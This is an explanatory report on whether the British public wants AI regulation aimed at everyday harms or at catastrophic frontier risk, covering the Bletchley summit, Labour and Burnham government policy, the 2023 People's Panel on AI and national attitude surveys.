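# Does the British public want AI rules on everyday harms or on frontier catastrophic risk?

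## The 2023 Bletchley summit and the argument over what the public wanted

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, hosted the AI Safety Summit, the first of its kind, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, attended along with the European Union, leading AI companies and some civil society groups. The main result was a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. Campaigners, researchers and ministers have since disagreed about what the British public wants from AI regulation. Some say people care most about harms that AI is already causing, while others say people fear catastrophe and want binding rules on the companies that build the most powerful systems.

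*Everyday harms* are harms from AI already in use, such as biased decisions, unfair dismissal, surveillance, fraud and deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people). *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and those likely to follow them. Frontier models can also do everyday harm, for instance when a criminal uses one to write fraudulent emails. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk that AI causes mass deaths or escapes human control, with extinction as the extreme case. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all tasks. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to "frontier model" as "an undefinable moving-target term" that leaves existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

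### Why the summit concentrated on frontier AI

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* named two risks for the meeting to address. One was misuse, where new AI capabilities help someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, or interfere with critical systems. The other was loss of control over advanced systems. The House of Lords Library, drawing on the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, describes both an active form of loss of control and a passive one, in which people stop exercising proper oversight of AI systems.

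Officials said the agenda was narrow because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the Council of Europe and other forums were already working on other harms, and that the summit was not meant "to minimise the wider societal risks". Taken at face value, this was a way to divide the work and implied no ranking of the risks. Some official texts did rank them, however. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, said in *What does the future of AI look like?* that "the biggest potential risk for the global community" lay in misuse and loss of control. A ministerial statement to Parliament after the summit reported that attendees found those two dangers, and the chance of sudden leaps in capability, "particularly pressing".

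*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, covers both everyday harms and frontier risk but promises more action on frontier risk. The countries called issues of human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". They also saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They welcomed other bodies' efforts on fairness and privacy, but set themselves an agenda on frontier risk: a shared scientific understanding of the dangers, national policies based on it, tools for safety testing and further summits.

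The summit also covered everyday harms. One roundtable, chaired by Marietje Schaake of the Stanford Cyber Policy Institute, discussed crime, elections and inequality, and its participants concluded that frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries* (2023). The countries do not say in the Declaration what their publics wanted, and they describe public trust and confidence as something for governments to foster.

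### The open letter of 30 October

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called the summit "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. Three groups coordinated it: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions; and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online. Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO were among the signatories.

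Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* quotes their complaint at length. They objected partly to the summit's subject matter and partly to who was invited. They described a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks from systems whose makers were also trying to shape the rules. For many millions of people, they wrote, the harms of AI "are felt in the here and now". They gave examples: an algorithm fires a worker; a lender profiles an applicant by identity or postcode; the authorities use biometric surveillance or "discredited predictive policing" (software meant to forecast who will offend or where). They also said a handful of large technology companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists.

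The signatories did not reject work on future dangers. They argued that success against present harms "will lay the foundations for managing future risks". This argument has some merit, because a regulator that has learned to examine a lender's scoring software has staff, legal powers and disclosure practices that it could later apply to a more capable system. The argument is weaker where the danger arises before anyone deploys a model. Rules on how employers and lenders use AI give a regulator no power over a developer that is training a system able to help design a pathogen, or over a developer whose model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are stolen. Someone could accept everything the letter asked for and still want separate rules for frontier developers.

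The letter is weak evidence of public opinion. The best-known claim to speak for the public comes from the press release, Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, rather than the letter itself. In it, the group's Abby Burke said that the signatories "represent the interests of millions of people". The TUC's unions alone had 5.5 million members, so the number is plausible, but representing people's interests is different from reporting their opinions. A union can fairly defend a warehouse worker's interest in not losing her job to a faulty algorithm, even if she has never thought about AI. That doesn't mean she would put algorithmic dismissal above the risk of an engineered pandemic, or that the union has asked her. Neither the press release nor the passages it quotes from the letter cite a survey. The sentence about "many millions" is a claim about who suffers harm, and it also has no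 figure to support it. The letter does show that a wide range of organisations objected to the agenda and wanted the communities most exposed to AI to have an "equal seat at the table".

Evidence of what the British public thinks about AI comes from deliberative panels, attitude surveys and commissioned polls. A deliberative panel is a small group of citizens, chosen by lot to reflect the population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Connected by Data ran one, the People's Panel on AI, around the time of the summit. An attitude survey asks a large sample many questions about different aspects of a subject. A polling company conducts a commissioned poll, but a client with a stake in the subject pays for it and often drafts the questions. For example, YouGov polled 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A panel can show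 what a few people conclude after they have had time and information, while surveys and polls reach far more people, most of whom answer without either.

### Sunak: reassurance without a poll

Sunak had begun describing how the public felt about AI months before the letter. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a statement in which hundreds of experts and industry leaders ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reported that he told broadcasters that day that "people will be concerned" by such reports and that he wanted them "to be reassured". The story was only a few hours old, and he was guessing at how people would react. Data on the question existed, and the following week YouGov (2023) cited his remark alongside its own survey figures.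 LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023) reported that on 7 June, as he prepared to meet President Biden, he said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering".

He took the same line at greater length in a speech on 26 October, before the summit (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He spoke of "new dangers and new fears" and offered listeners "peace of mind" three times. He warned of chemical and biological weapons, fraud, child sexual abuse material and, in the most extreme case, humanity losing control of AI completely. He said this last possibility was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". As evidence he cited the experts' statement and a set of government papers published that day, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, but no polling.

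So the speech rests on an untested assumption that the public was afraid and wanted calming. Sunak did not conclude that people wanted new laws. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", since nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He pointed instead to £100 million already committed to an expert taskforce and announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that would test new models. A frightened public might equally have wanted binding rules, and the speech contains no evidence about which it preferred.

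Another possibility is that most people were paying little attention. Gill judged the summit a success that voters "aren't likely to notice" in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government the week after the summit. That too was a guess, but about salience, or how readily an issue comes to mind, rather than how much it worries people once someone raises it.

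### Labour's pledge and the delayed bill

The Labour Party went into the 2024 general election promising the law that Sunak had put off. Its manifesto pledged "binding regulation" for the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024) reported on 13 June. The same sentence of the manifesto, which Computer Weekly quotes in full, also promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour paired a frontier rule with an everyday one and did not rank them. Its victory that July is weak evidence of what voters thought of either, because people don't vote on each line of a manifesto.

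The new government repeated the frontier half of the pledge in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its planned legislation. The law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* that neither the speech nor the briefing notes explained what developers would be required to do. The closest thing to a plan was a promise Peter Kyle had made in February, before the election and his appointment as technology secretary, to make sharing safety test information a legal requirement.

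By January 2025 the emphasis had moved to growth. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, said that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it" and promised a twentyfold increase in public computing power (Starmer, 2025). He acknowledged that such rapid change "can be worrying", particularly "when experts warn about safety risks". He said more about the worries he imagined families having over schools and hospital waiting times, and offered AI as a remedy. Later in the speech he described fear of new technology as a mindset to change, arguing that people who dwell on a small risk miss a massive opportunity. Like Sunak, he cited no survey to support his account of the public's feelings. Sunak had treated fear of AI as a reason for government to show that it was in charge, whereas Starmer treated it partly as an obstacle to adoption.

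Campaigners responded with a poll. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reported the ControlAI poll three weeks later, along with a statement by 16 lawmakers who wanted Labour to keep its promise on the most powerful systems. "The British public is very clear about what they want," said Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's director. Miotti had a poll to cite, although ControlAI had commissioned it, while the 2023 letter had cited none. Perrigo also reported that the government had repeatedly delayed its AI bill, and that AISI could test models but could not compel companies to change or withhold them. The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute later that year.

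The bill still had not appeared in January 2026. In a House of Lords debate, one speaker complained that ministers had "stalled" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker was concerned about business confidence, because companies had to prepare for heavy rules that might never come.

### Burnham and the line in the sand

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in the week of 23 July 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), and both camps were soon pressing him. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked him to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The same month, Open Rights Group's *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026) called for bans on software that claims to predict crime and on AI decisions about asylum, welfare and policing.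 It accused Starmer of abandoning the manifesto promise that supporters of frontier rules had been invoking since 2025. The wording of that promise fits the case for frontier rules better, since Labour had promised "binding regulation" for the makers of the most powerful models and, among everyday harms, had named only deepfakes.

Ministers resisted a general bill through the autumn. Lord Wood of Anfield, replying for the government to a question about superintelligence, said that existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law and a shortage of energy and data centres already prevented anyone from building superintelligence in Britain. John Buyers, a technology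 lawyer, said this overstated the law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim rather than a ban (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, including that the state had no legal right to examine models and no power to halt their deployment.

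On 30 November, Burnham changed the tone but not the legislative plan. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could build their successors without human control. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The compact's four principles are human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for public benefit.

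The public appears in the statement as an audience that governments should tell about the risks and that should be able to feel confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham cited no survey showing that people lacked this confidence or wanted these principles. When MPs questioned him that day, he said the intervention had come from AISI and from conversations with AI companies and other leaders, according to the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. That is a respectable basis for policy, since AISI has seen the models and the public has not, but it does not show what the public wants.

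Burnham also cited a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that two days later Narayan advised people to open a second bank account as a precaution. A missed benefit payment is as everyday a harm as any in the 2023 letter, yet Burnham raised the attack in the same statement as his warning about AI beyond human control.

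A British AI bill still has no date. Asked about one on 30 November, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for comprehensive legislation, with duties proportionate to each system's risk. In its reply of 20 November, the government stressed the continuing role of existing regulators. Ministers intend to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services and data centres, though Burnham conceded that it does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

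## The People's Panel on AI and how its method differs from a poll

The claim that the public puts everyday harms first is based partly on the People's Panel on AI. Connected by Data brought the panel to London on 31 October 2023, the day after the open letter came out, to follow the summit and the events around it and then recommend what should happen next.

### Recruitment and four days in London

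The Sortition Foundation, which selects citizens by lot, sent details to people on an opt-in list. More than 490 expressed an interest, and the foundation drew a stratified random sample of 12 (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*). The group had an even gender split, ages from 22 to 70 and an ethnic mix close to that of the UK. Some members could confidently explain AI and others were completely new to it. The foundation also balanced the group by region, by town and country, and by how deprived members' home areas were (Tennison and Davies, *Let's give people power over AI*), although everyone came from England. All 12 joined an introductory video call on 25 October, but the organisers thanked only 11 by name at the end and later wrote of an 11-person panel.

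On that first call, members named the AI issues already on their minds. They were hopeful about healthcare. They asked about social media algorithms, manipulated information, jobs, growing reliance on AI, and whether AI could "get into the wrong hands". Misuse was therefore among their concerns before they heard any speakers in London.

Hopkins Van Mil, a social research company, led the discussions. The first day began with AI that panel members already knew, such as smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery. Members then went to the AI Fringe, a programme of public events alongside the summit, and heard Nick Clegg of Meta and Madhumita Murgia of the *Financial Times*, followed by a discussion of AI safety. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation, one of the panel's funders, contributed to the closing hour of reflection (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*).

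On the second day, members tried out ChatGPT and talked with scientists at the Hopes and Fears Lab, a project of the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public (KCESP). KCESP recorded that the topics at the lab included health, work, creativity and truth. At a Fringe session, members asked whether the whole debate was "the wrong way around" and should start from what is good for society.

On the third day, members attended Fringe sessions on work and then watched a recording of the summit's closing plenary. They then questioned four experts, including an official from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), about who should govern AI, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023). On Friday 3 November, members drafted recommendations in the morning and presented them in the afternoon to an audience that included people from Google and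 the trade body techUK.

### The seven recommendations

Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, published the panel's verdict the same day. Members asked for:

1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, and includes the global south.
2. A British system of AI governance centred on citizens, in which scientists, ethicists, companies and civil society supply evidence and citizens share in the decisions.
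3. Work to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities, covering its opportunities and risks such as addiction to social media.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training that employers might fund through a dedicated "tax pot".
5. A continued national conversation on AI, with the panel itself kept in being.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
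7. Transparency from everyone involved at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models.

The flight recorder is the most concrete technical proposal. It would protect a company's intellectual property in normal use but make the record available when something went wrong. The AI Fringe's report on the week, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, describes it as a tamper-proof audit trail for investigators and inquiries. It would help a worker find out why software had dismissed her, but it would help less with catastrophic risk, where the aim is to prevent the first accident. Aviation regulators also certify aircraft before they carry passengers, but the panel's seven recommendations include no equivalent for AI, such as a licence or a mandatory test before release.

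### Did the panel put current harms first?

None of the recommendations ranks one class of harm above another. Most are about who should take part in decisions, and a global body or a citizen-centred British system could deal with either a lender's scoring software or a frontier model. The recommendations on awareness and training, however, lean towards everyday life.

On the last morning, members also reviewed the summit and the Fringe. They were glad that the Bletchley Declaration had acknowledged the importance of AI safety, and they welcomed comparisons with nuclear and airline safety. They had wanted to hear more about current harms, "particularly through social media", and about "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction". They had also wanted more on climate, the power of technologists and the role of citizens. Since members wanted to hear more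 about both current harms and weapons, their request about current harms is not proof of the panel's priorities.

That request covers only part of the frontier-risk agenda. It concerns the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction, and neither the recommendations nor the review mentions AI escaping human control.

The subjects members discussed most support the view that the public wants rules on everyday harms. Members were particularly concerned about work, and they worried that social media harms mental health and spreads misinformation. Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* summarises the limits they wanted: AI should not widen inequality, profile people in ways that undermine equality, abuse personal data or replace judges and jurors. Members also wanted laws with real penalties, and they asked why Britain was not following the European Union towards binding rules. They asked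 for protection from both biased software and AI weapons, but nobody had made them choose between the two.

### The evaluation and the panel's influence

The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation. On the third day the evaluator called the project "highly ambitious" and credited the team and the panel with the flexibility to make it work. The evaluator was judging the process a day before the recommendations existed, so the comments are not evidence of their influence. Henrietta Hopkins, who led the sessions, had worried that six weeks from design to delivery was too short for proper deliberation. She concluded afterwards that the speed had created momentum (Connected by Data, 2024), though she was assessing her own company's work.

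Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) describes the organisation's policy brief, which drew on the evaluation. The brief called on organisers of future summits to run a similar panel alongside them, on sponsors to pay for it and on decision-makers to use the results. Two members opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December 2023, and the group went on meeting monthly by video. These suggest that the panel had an audience among people who work on technology policy. They do not show that a minister changed a decision, and the panel had no promise of a government response. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sketches a hypothetical British citizens' assembly on AI persuasion, in which 100 people would meet for 60 hours and the government would commit in advance to answering their main recommendations in public.

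### What 12 people can show and what 2,344 can

A simple random sample gives everyone in the population the same chance of selection. If a 12-person panel were chosen this way and half its members held some view, the usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 12), or about 28 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 78%. The formula is approximate for a group this small, but an exact calculation gives almost the same range. With 2,344 people, as in YouGov's poll for ControlAI, the formula gives a margin of about 2 points.

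A small panel can also miss a view completely. If one person in ten holds it, there is a 28% chance that nobody in a random group of 12 will.

Real samples have other problems that these margins do not measure. The panel's members had joined a contact list, volunteered and had four days to spare. YouGov questions people who have signed up to take surveys. The Sortition Foundation balanced its group on age, place and familiarity with AI, but not on how much people feared catastrophe. So even a unanimous panel could not reliably show what share of Britons holds an opinion.

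In *People's Panel on AI*, Davies said that deliberation could "dig deeper than polling" and bring out considered opinions. Panel members argue, change their minds and end with reasons and proposals, whereas a poll records a quick reaction. Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who advised the panel, saw a use for both large surveys, which capture attitudes, and deliberation, which suits decisions that involve trade-offs.

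The two methods can therefore produce different results without either being wrong. Someone may tell a pollster in ten seconds that extinction worries her, then spend four days talking mostly about her job, because she knows more about it or because the speakers focused on jobs. Panel members can also suggest answers that no pollster thought to offer. A multiple-choice question probably would not have produced the flight recorder, for example. However, a group's agreed list hides dissent. The panel's members did not agree on every point, and the published recommendations do not include vote counts.

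Some researchers combine the methods. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* describes "deliberative polling", in which 144 people in 18 small groups learned about an AI tool for public services and gave their views in discussion and as numbers. On the same simple assumptions, 144 people would give a margin of error of about 8 points, which is still wide but narrow enough to tell a large majority from an even split.

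### Who chose the speakers?

*AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024), a guide for people running AI projects, lists groupthink, a framework fixed in advance and a small sample among the weaknesses of citizens' juries. The People's Panel was exposed to all three. The choice of framework most needs scrutiny, because Connected by Data had already taken a public position in the open letter, which Mozilla, the panel's "anchor funder", had signed.

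The programme also favoured AI's present effects. Milltown Partners, which ran the Fringe, wanted to discuss AI's effects on society now "rather than purely existential harms", according to Connected by Data. Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public* reported that Connected by Data had set up the panel partly in response to the summit's narrow focus. None of the speakers named in the organisers' bulletins came from a group devoted to catastrophic risk, but work had several advocates. Neff's *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023) described a Fringe discussion of jobs and skills on the morning of 2 November with Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work. Gilbert was also one of the four experts the panel questioned that day, and the panel made a recommendation on training that Friday.

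The convenors also had firm views about fear. Tennison and Davies argued that talk of "frontier" technology stops people from questioning how it fits into their lives, and Connected by Data later referred to "uninformed" fears of "robots taking over". Members did grow more hopeful as they learned what AI could not do. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (Davies, 2023) describes their surprise that ChatGPT, relying on data from January 2022, named Boris Johnson as prime minister. The error is a good reason to distrust a 2023 chatbot on current affairs, but a poor one to worry less about the more capable systems that frontier rules are meant to cover.

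A different programme might have given the panel different worries. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about a book, co-written by Soares, that predicts human extinction from AI. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. These people had chosen to attend, so the figure cannot represent Americans in general, let alone Britons. Still, an evening about extinction prepares people for the question very differently from a week that begins with smart speakers.

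Connected by Data put safeguards in place. A separate organisation picked the members and another led the discussions, while an advisory group and an evaluator observed. Members could question experts directly, and they heard from Meta and the government as well as campaigners. The best evidence that they kept their independence is their request about weapons of mass destruction, which the programme did little to encourage.

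There is also a case for deliberation that does not depend on this panel. Before the summit, the UK Government claimed to have held a "truly inclusive public dialogue", but its partners were bodies such as the Royal Society and techUK, and Davies noted that few if any members of the public had taken part directly. Margaret Colling, a panel member, told the AI UK conference in 2024 that she had never expected to form "cohesive opinions" on something so technical. She argued that ordinary people can judge whatever affects their daily lives if given the relevant information. Polls can steer people too, through the choice of questions. The remedy for a panel is to repeat it with other convenors and speakers and see which conclusions hold.

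### Later British deliberations

Others have since used the same method, mostly on narrower subjects. In September 2024 ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, and its partners brought together 40 people in Cambridge and Liverpool to discuss AI in policing, education, energy and health. Hopkins Van Mil and the Kavli Centre were again involved. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports on a dialogue of about 13.5 hours that the research company Ipsos ran with DSIT's support. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) discussed with diverse communities what AI "for public good" should mean, and found that people saw economic growth as only one part of it.

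None of these exercises centred on catastrophic risk, so if participants did not raise it, that does not show they thought it unimportant. People at a Royal Academy of Engineering event in London did fear a loss of human oversight, but they were talking about driverless vehicles. Participants do sometimes stray from the set subject. DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue exploring views towards the development and use* (2026) reports that facilitators wanted to discuss AI trained on sensitive data, but participants kept turning to ChatGPT, probably because of media coverage.

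In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh held a one-day assembly of 99 people from government, the NHS, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. Despite its size, the assembly is weaker evidence of public opinion than a panel chosen by lot, because it was a gathering of stakeholders. The university's report, *Governing the Future* (2026), recommended a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society.

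The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* for a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, that could slow the development of dangerously powerful systems. The Citizens' Track on AI, a separate campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, aims to build citizen deliberation into international AI governance.

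## What attitude surveys by research institutes and government found

Large surveys can show how common a worry is, which a panel of 12 people cannot. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, have run two surveys of attitudes to AI, and the government has run several of its own. Most of the questions concern everyday harms, so most of the findings do too. In 2023 one government survey asked people to pick AI's greatest risks from a list that included both everyday harms and catastrophic risks. Which kind worried people more depends on how one classes the fear of losing jobs.

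### The Ada Lovelace and Turing surveys

*How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 4,010 adults in Britain in November and December 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the fieldwork began, so the answers come from before the surge of interest in chatbots. The researchers asked about 17 specific uses of AI, from unlocking a phone by face to autonomous weapons, because people understand the general term in different ways. Each person said how beneficial and how concerning nine of these uses were.

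The second, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. They belonged to a standing panel run by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), which invites randomly selected people to join. This avoids a weakness of the People's Panel, whose members had volunteered. NatCen invited 5,650 panel members, and 62% took part. The new questionnaire covered only eight uses of AI, including two additions: mental health chatbots and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT.

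In both surveys, people chose from a list of things that would make them more comfortable with AI. The share choosing laws and regulations rose from 62% to 72%, and the share choosing a procedure for appealing against AI decisions rose from 59% to 65%. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), the statement accompanying the second survey, called this "strong public demand" for laws and regulation. That is a slightly stronger claim than the answers support, because someone could find a law reassuring without wanting Parliament to pass it, especially if it would delay a useful medical tool. The question didn't mention such drawbacks.

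Other answers support the Institute's reading better. In the second survey, 88% said it was important that government or regulators, and not just companies, could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. In the Institute's December 2025 polling, 89% backed an independent regulator. But a regulator could focus on lenders' software or on frontier models, so support for having one does not show which the public would put first.

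Concern grew about all six uses of AI covered by both surveys. AI that assesses welfare claims, which has attracted the most political interest, concerned 44% of people in the first survey and 59% in the second. That rise is too large for sampling error alone to explain, but the Institute warns that such comparisons suggest a trend but do not prove it, because the first survey left out Northern Ireland and the two samples differed in composition.

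Only 18% of people in the second survey had heard of AI being used for welfare claims, so at least two thirds of those who found it concerning must have learned of it from the questionnaire. Their concern may be sensible, but it doesn't show that they were thinking about automated welfare decisions beforehand. Polls about extinction have the same problem, and it would be inconsistent to discount only those polls because of it.

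People also gave slightly different reasons from those in the campaigners' 2023 letter, which stressed profiling and discrimination. On welfare claims, 60% worried that officials would rely too heavily on the software, and 60% that it would take less account of individual circumstances. Only 14% thought it more likely than a welfare officer to discriminate, while 39% thought it less likely. People worried more about bias in the case of LLMs, with half concerned that biased training data would affect them.

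### Differences by ethnicity and income

For the second survey, the Institute recruited extra people from groups that surveys tend to miss. Police use of facial recognition concerned 39% of the public, but 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents. AI in welfare decisions concerned 71% of Black respondents, compared with 59% of the public. Only 198 Black people took part, about half the number the Institute had wanted, so the figures for them are less certain.

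Four in five Black respondents, and the same share of Asian respondents, thought LLMs beneficial, compared with 63% of the public, so these groups were not warier of all uses of AI. After the researchers controlled for income, education and other characteristics, Black respondents' overall balance of benefit and concern no longer differed significantly from other people's.

Income mattered more consistently. People on low incomes saw less benefit relative to their concern than others did in most of the eight uses, even after the same kind of statistical adjustment. The Institute defined a low income as a household income of £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size. It suggests that people in this group may fear unfair decisions about benefits and loans, but did not test this. However, they were slightly less concerned than average about LLMs, at 42% against 47%.

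These differences, which a national average doesn't show, give some support to the 2023 letter's demand that the communities most exposed to AI should have a say, whatever the rest of the public thinks about catastrophic risk.

### Reported experience of harm

In the second survey, 67% of people said they had encountered at least one of four online harms a few times or more, and 39% said they had done so many times. False information was the most common, at 61%, followed by fraud and deepfakes, at 58% each, and material that encouraged hatred, abuse or violence, at 39%. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 85% had encountered deepfakes.

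The figures are high but imprecise, because the question covered harms that may have involved AI, and for each harm at least 20% of people were unsure whether it had. People can also see a deepfake without being harmed by it. The results do show that these harms are familiar, which is a good reason to expect support for rules against them. But they can't show that people consider these harms worse than a catastrophe, because the question asked about experience and the catastrophe hasn't happened.

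### Where catastrophe could have appeared

Asking about named uses makes it clear to everyone what they are answering about. But a questionnaire built around uses will not cover the loss of control of AI unless the researchers add it separately, because losing control is not a use that any company or government department would offer as a service.

Autonomous weapons were the closest thing to a catastrophic risk in the first survey, and 71% of people found them somewhat or very concerning. The figure for driverless cars was 72%. Each person answered about only one of the two, so nobody compared them directly, but the similar figures suggest that the scale did not measure how much damage people thought a technology could do. If it had, weapons would presumably have scored well above cars. Concern about autonomous weapons is also not necessarily concern about catastrophe, because a weapon that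 selects its own targets can be dangerous without causing mass deaths or escaping human control.

The Institute dropped autonomous weapons and several other uses from the second survey so that everyone could answer every question. For each remaining use, people ticked their concerns on a list. The list for LLMs included weaker thinking skills (ticked by 66%), offensive or harmful content (47%), job cuts (42%) and energy use (26%), but not loss of control or help with making weapons. Someone whose main fear was superintelligence could only tick "something else", which 5% of respondents chose. That low figure is only weak evidence that few people had catastrophe in mind, because survey respondents seldom write in their own answers.

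One set of questions is relevant to the debate about frontier rules. The Institute asked about four powers for government or regulators: to stop the use of harmful products, monitor risks, develop safety standards and obtain safety information from developers. It chose these powers because they were relevant to a future AI bill. More than 75% of people called such powers very important. Before the election, Peter Kyle had promised a version of the fourth, which would make companies share safety test information. Supporters of frontier rules can fairly cite this result, although the questions did not mention frontier models.

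### The 2023 tracker and the problem of job loss

The government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, allowed a more direct comparison. Published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), it includes online responses from 4,225 adults, collected between 11 and 23 August 2023. They chose up to three of the greatest risks to society from a list of possible AI risks.

Job losses were the top risk, at 45%, followed by the loss of human creativity and problem-solving skills at 35% and humans losing control of AI at 34%. The use of AI for cyber-crime and terrorism drew 23%, as did AI decisions that people cannot understand or explain. Biased AI that leads to unfair outcomes drew 14%.

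The CDEI labelled loss of control, cyber-crime and terrorism "existential", and bias and unexplained decisions "near-term". The "existential" label is odd for cyber-crime, which includes ordinary online fraud as well as attacks on power grids. The CDEI put job loss in neither group.

The totals depend heavily on that decision. The table gives the number of choices per 100 people, counting lost creativity as an everyday harm and keeping the CDEI's label for cyber-crime and terrorism.

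| How job loss is classed | Choices for everyday harms | Choices for frontier or catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| As an everyday harm | 117 | 57 |
| As neither | 72 | 57 |
| As a danger of frontier AI | 72 | 102 |

The result also depends on how other items are classified. If lost creativity is excluded along with job loss, everyday harms fall to 37 and the catastrophic group leads with 57. If cyber-crime and terrorism is then counted as an everyday harm, the everyday side leads again, by 60 to 34. These totals count choices, not people, and one person could make three. The side with more items on the list also tends to get a higher total.

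Comparing single items avoids most of these problems. More than twice as many people chose loss of control as chose bias, and loss of control led unexplained decisions by 11 points. Bias and unexplained decisions are central to the case for regulating how employers, lenders and public bodies use AI. The tracker therefore contradicts the idea that the public regards loss of control as a distraction, although more people worried about work.

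The CDEI thought that the recognition of existential risks probably reflected how prominent those risks had been in the preceding months, which included the experts' statement on extinction in May. But news coverage also affects which everyday harms people think of, and views people pick up from the news are still their own.

### Is losing a job to AI an everyday harm?

Unemployment falls between everyday harms and catastrophic risks, because it is not a catastrophic risk but many people do not think AI is causing it yet. The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026 for *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a report by the Policy Institute at King's College London. Of these, 32% said AI was mainly replacing workers now, and 47% expected it to be doing so in five years.

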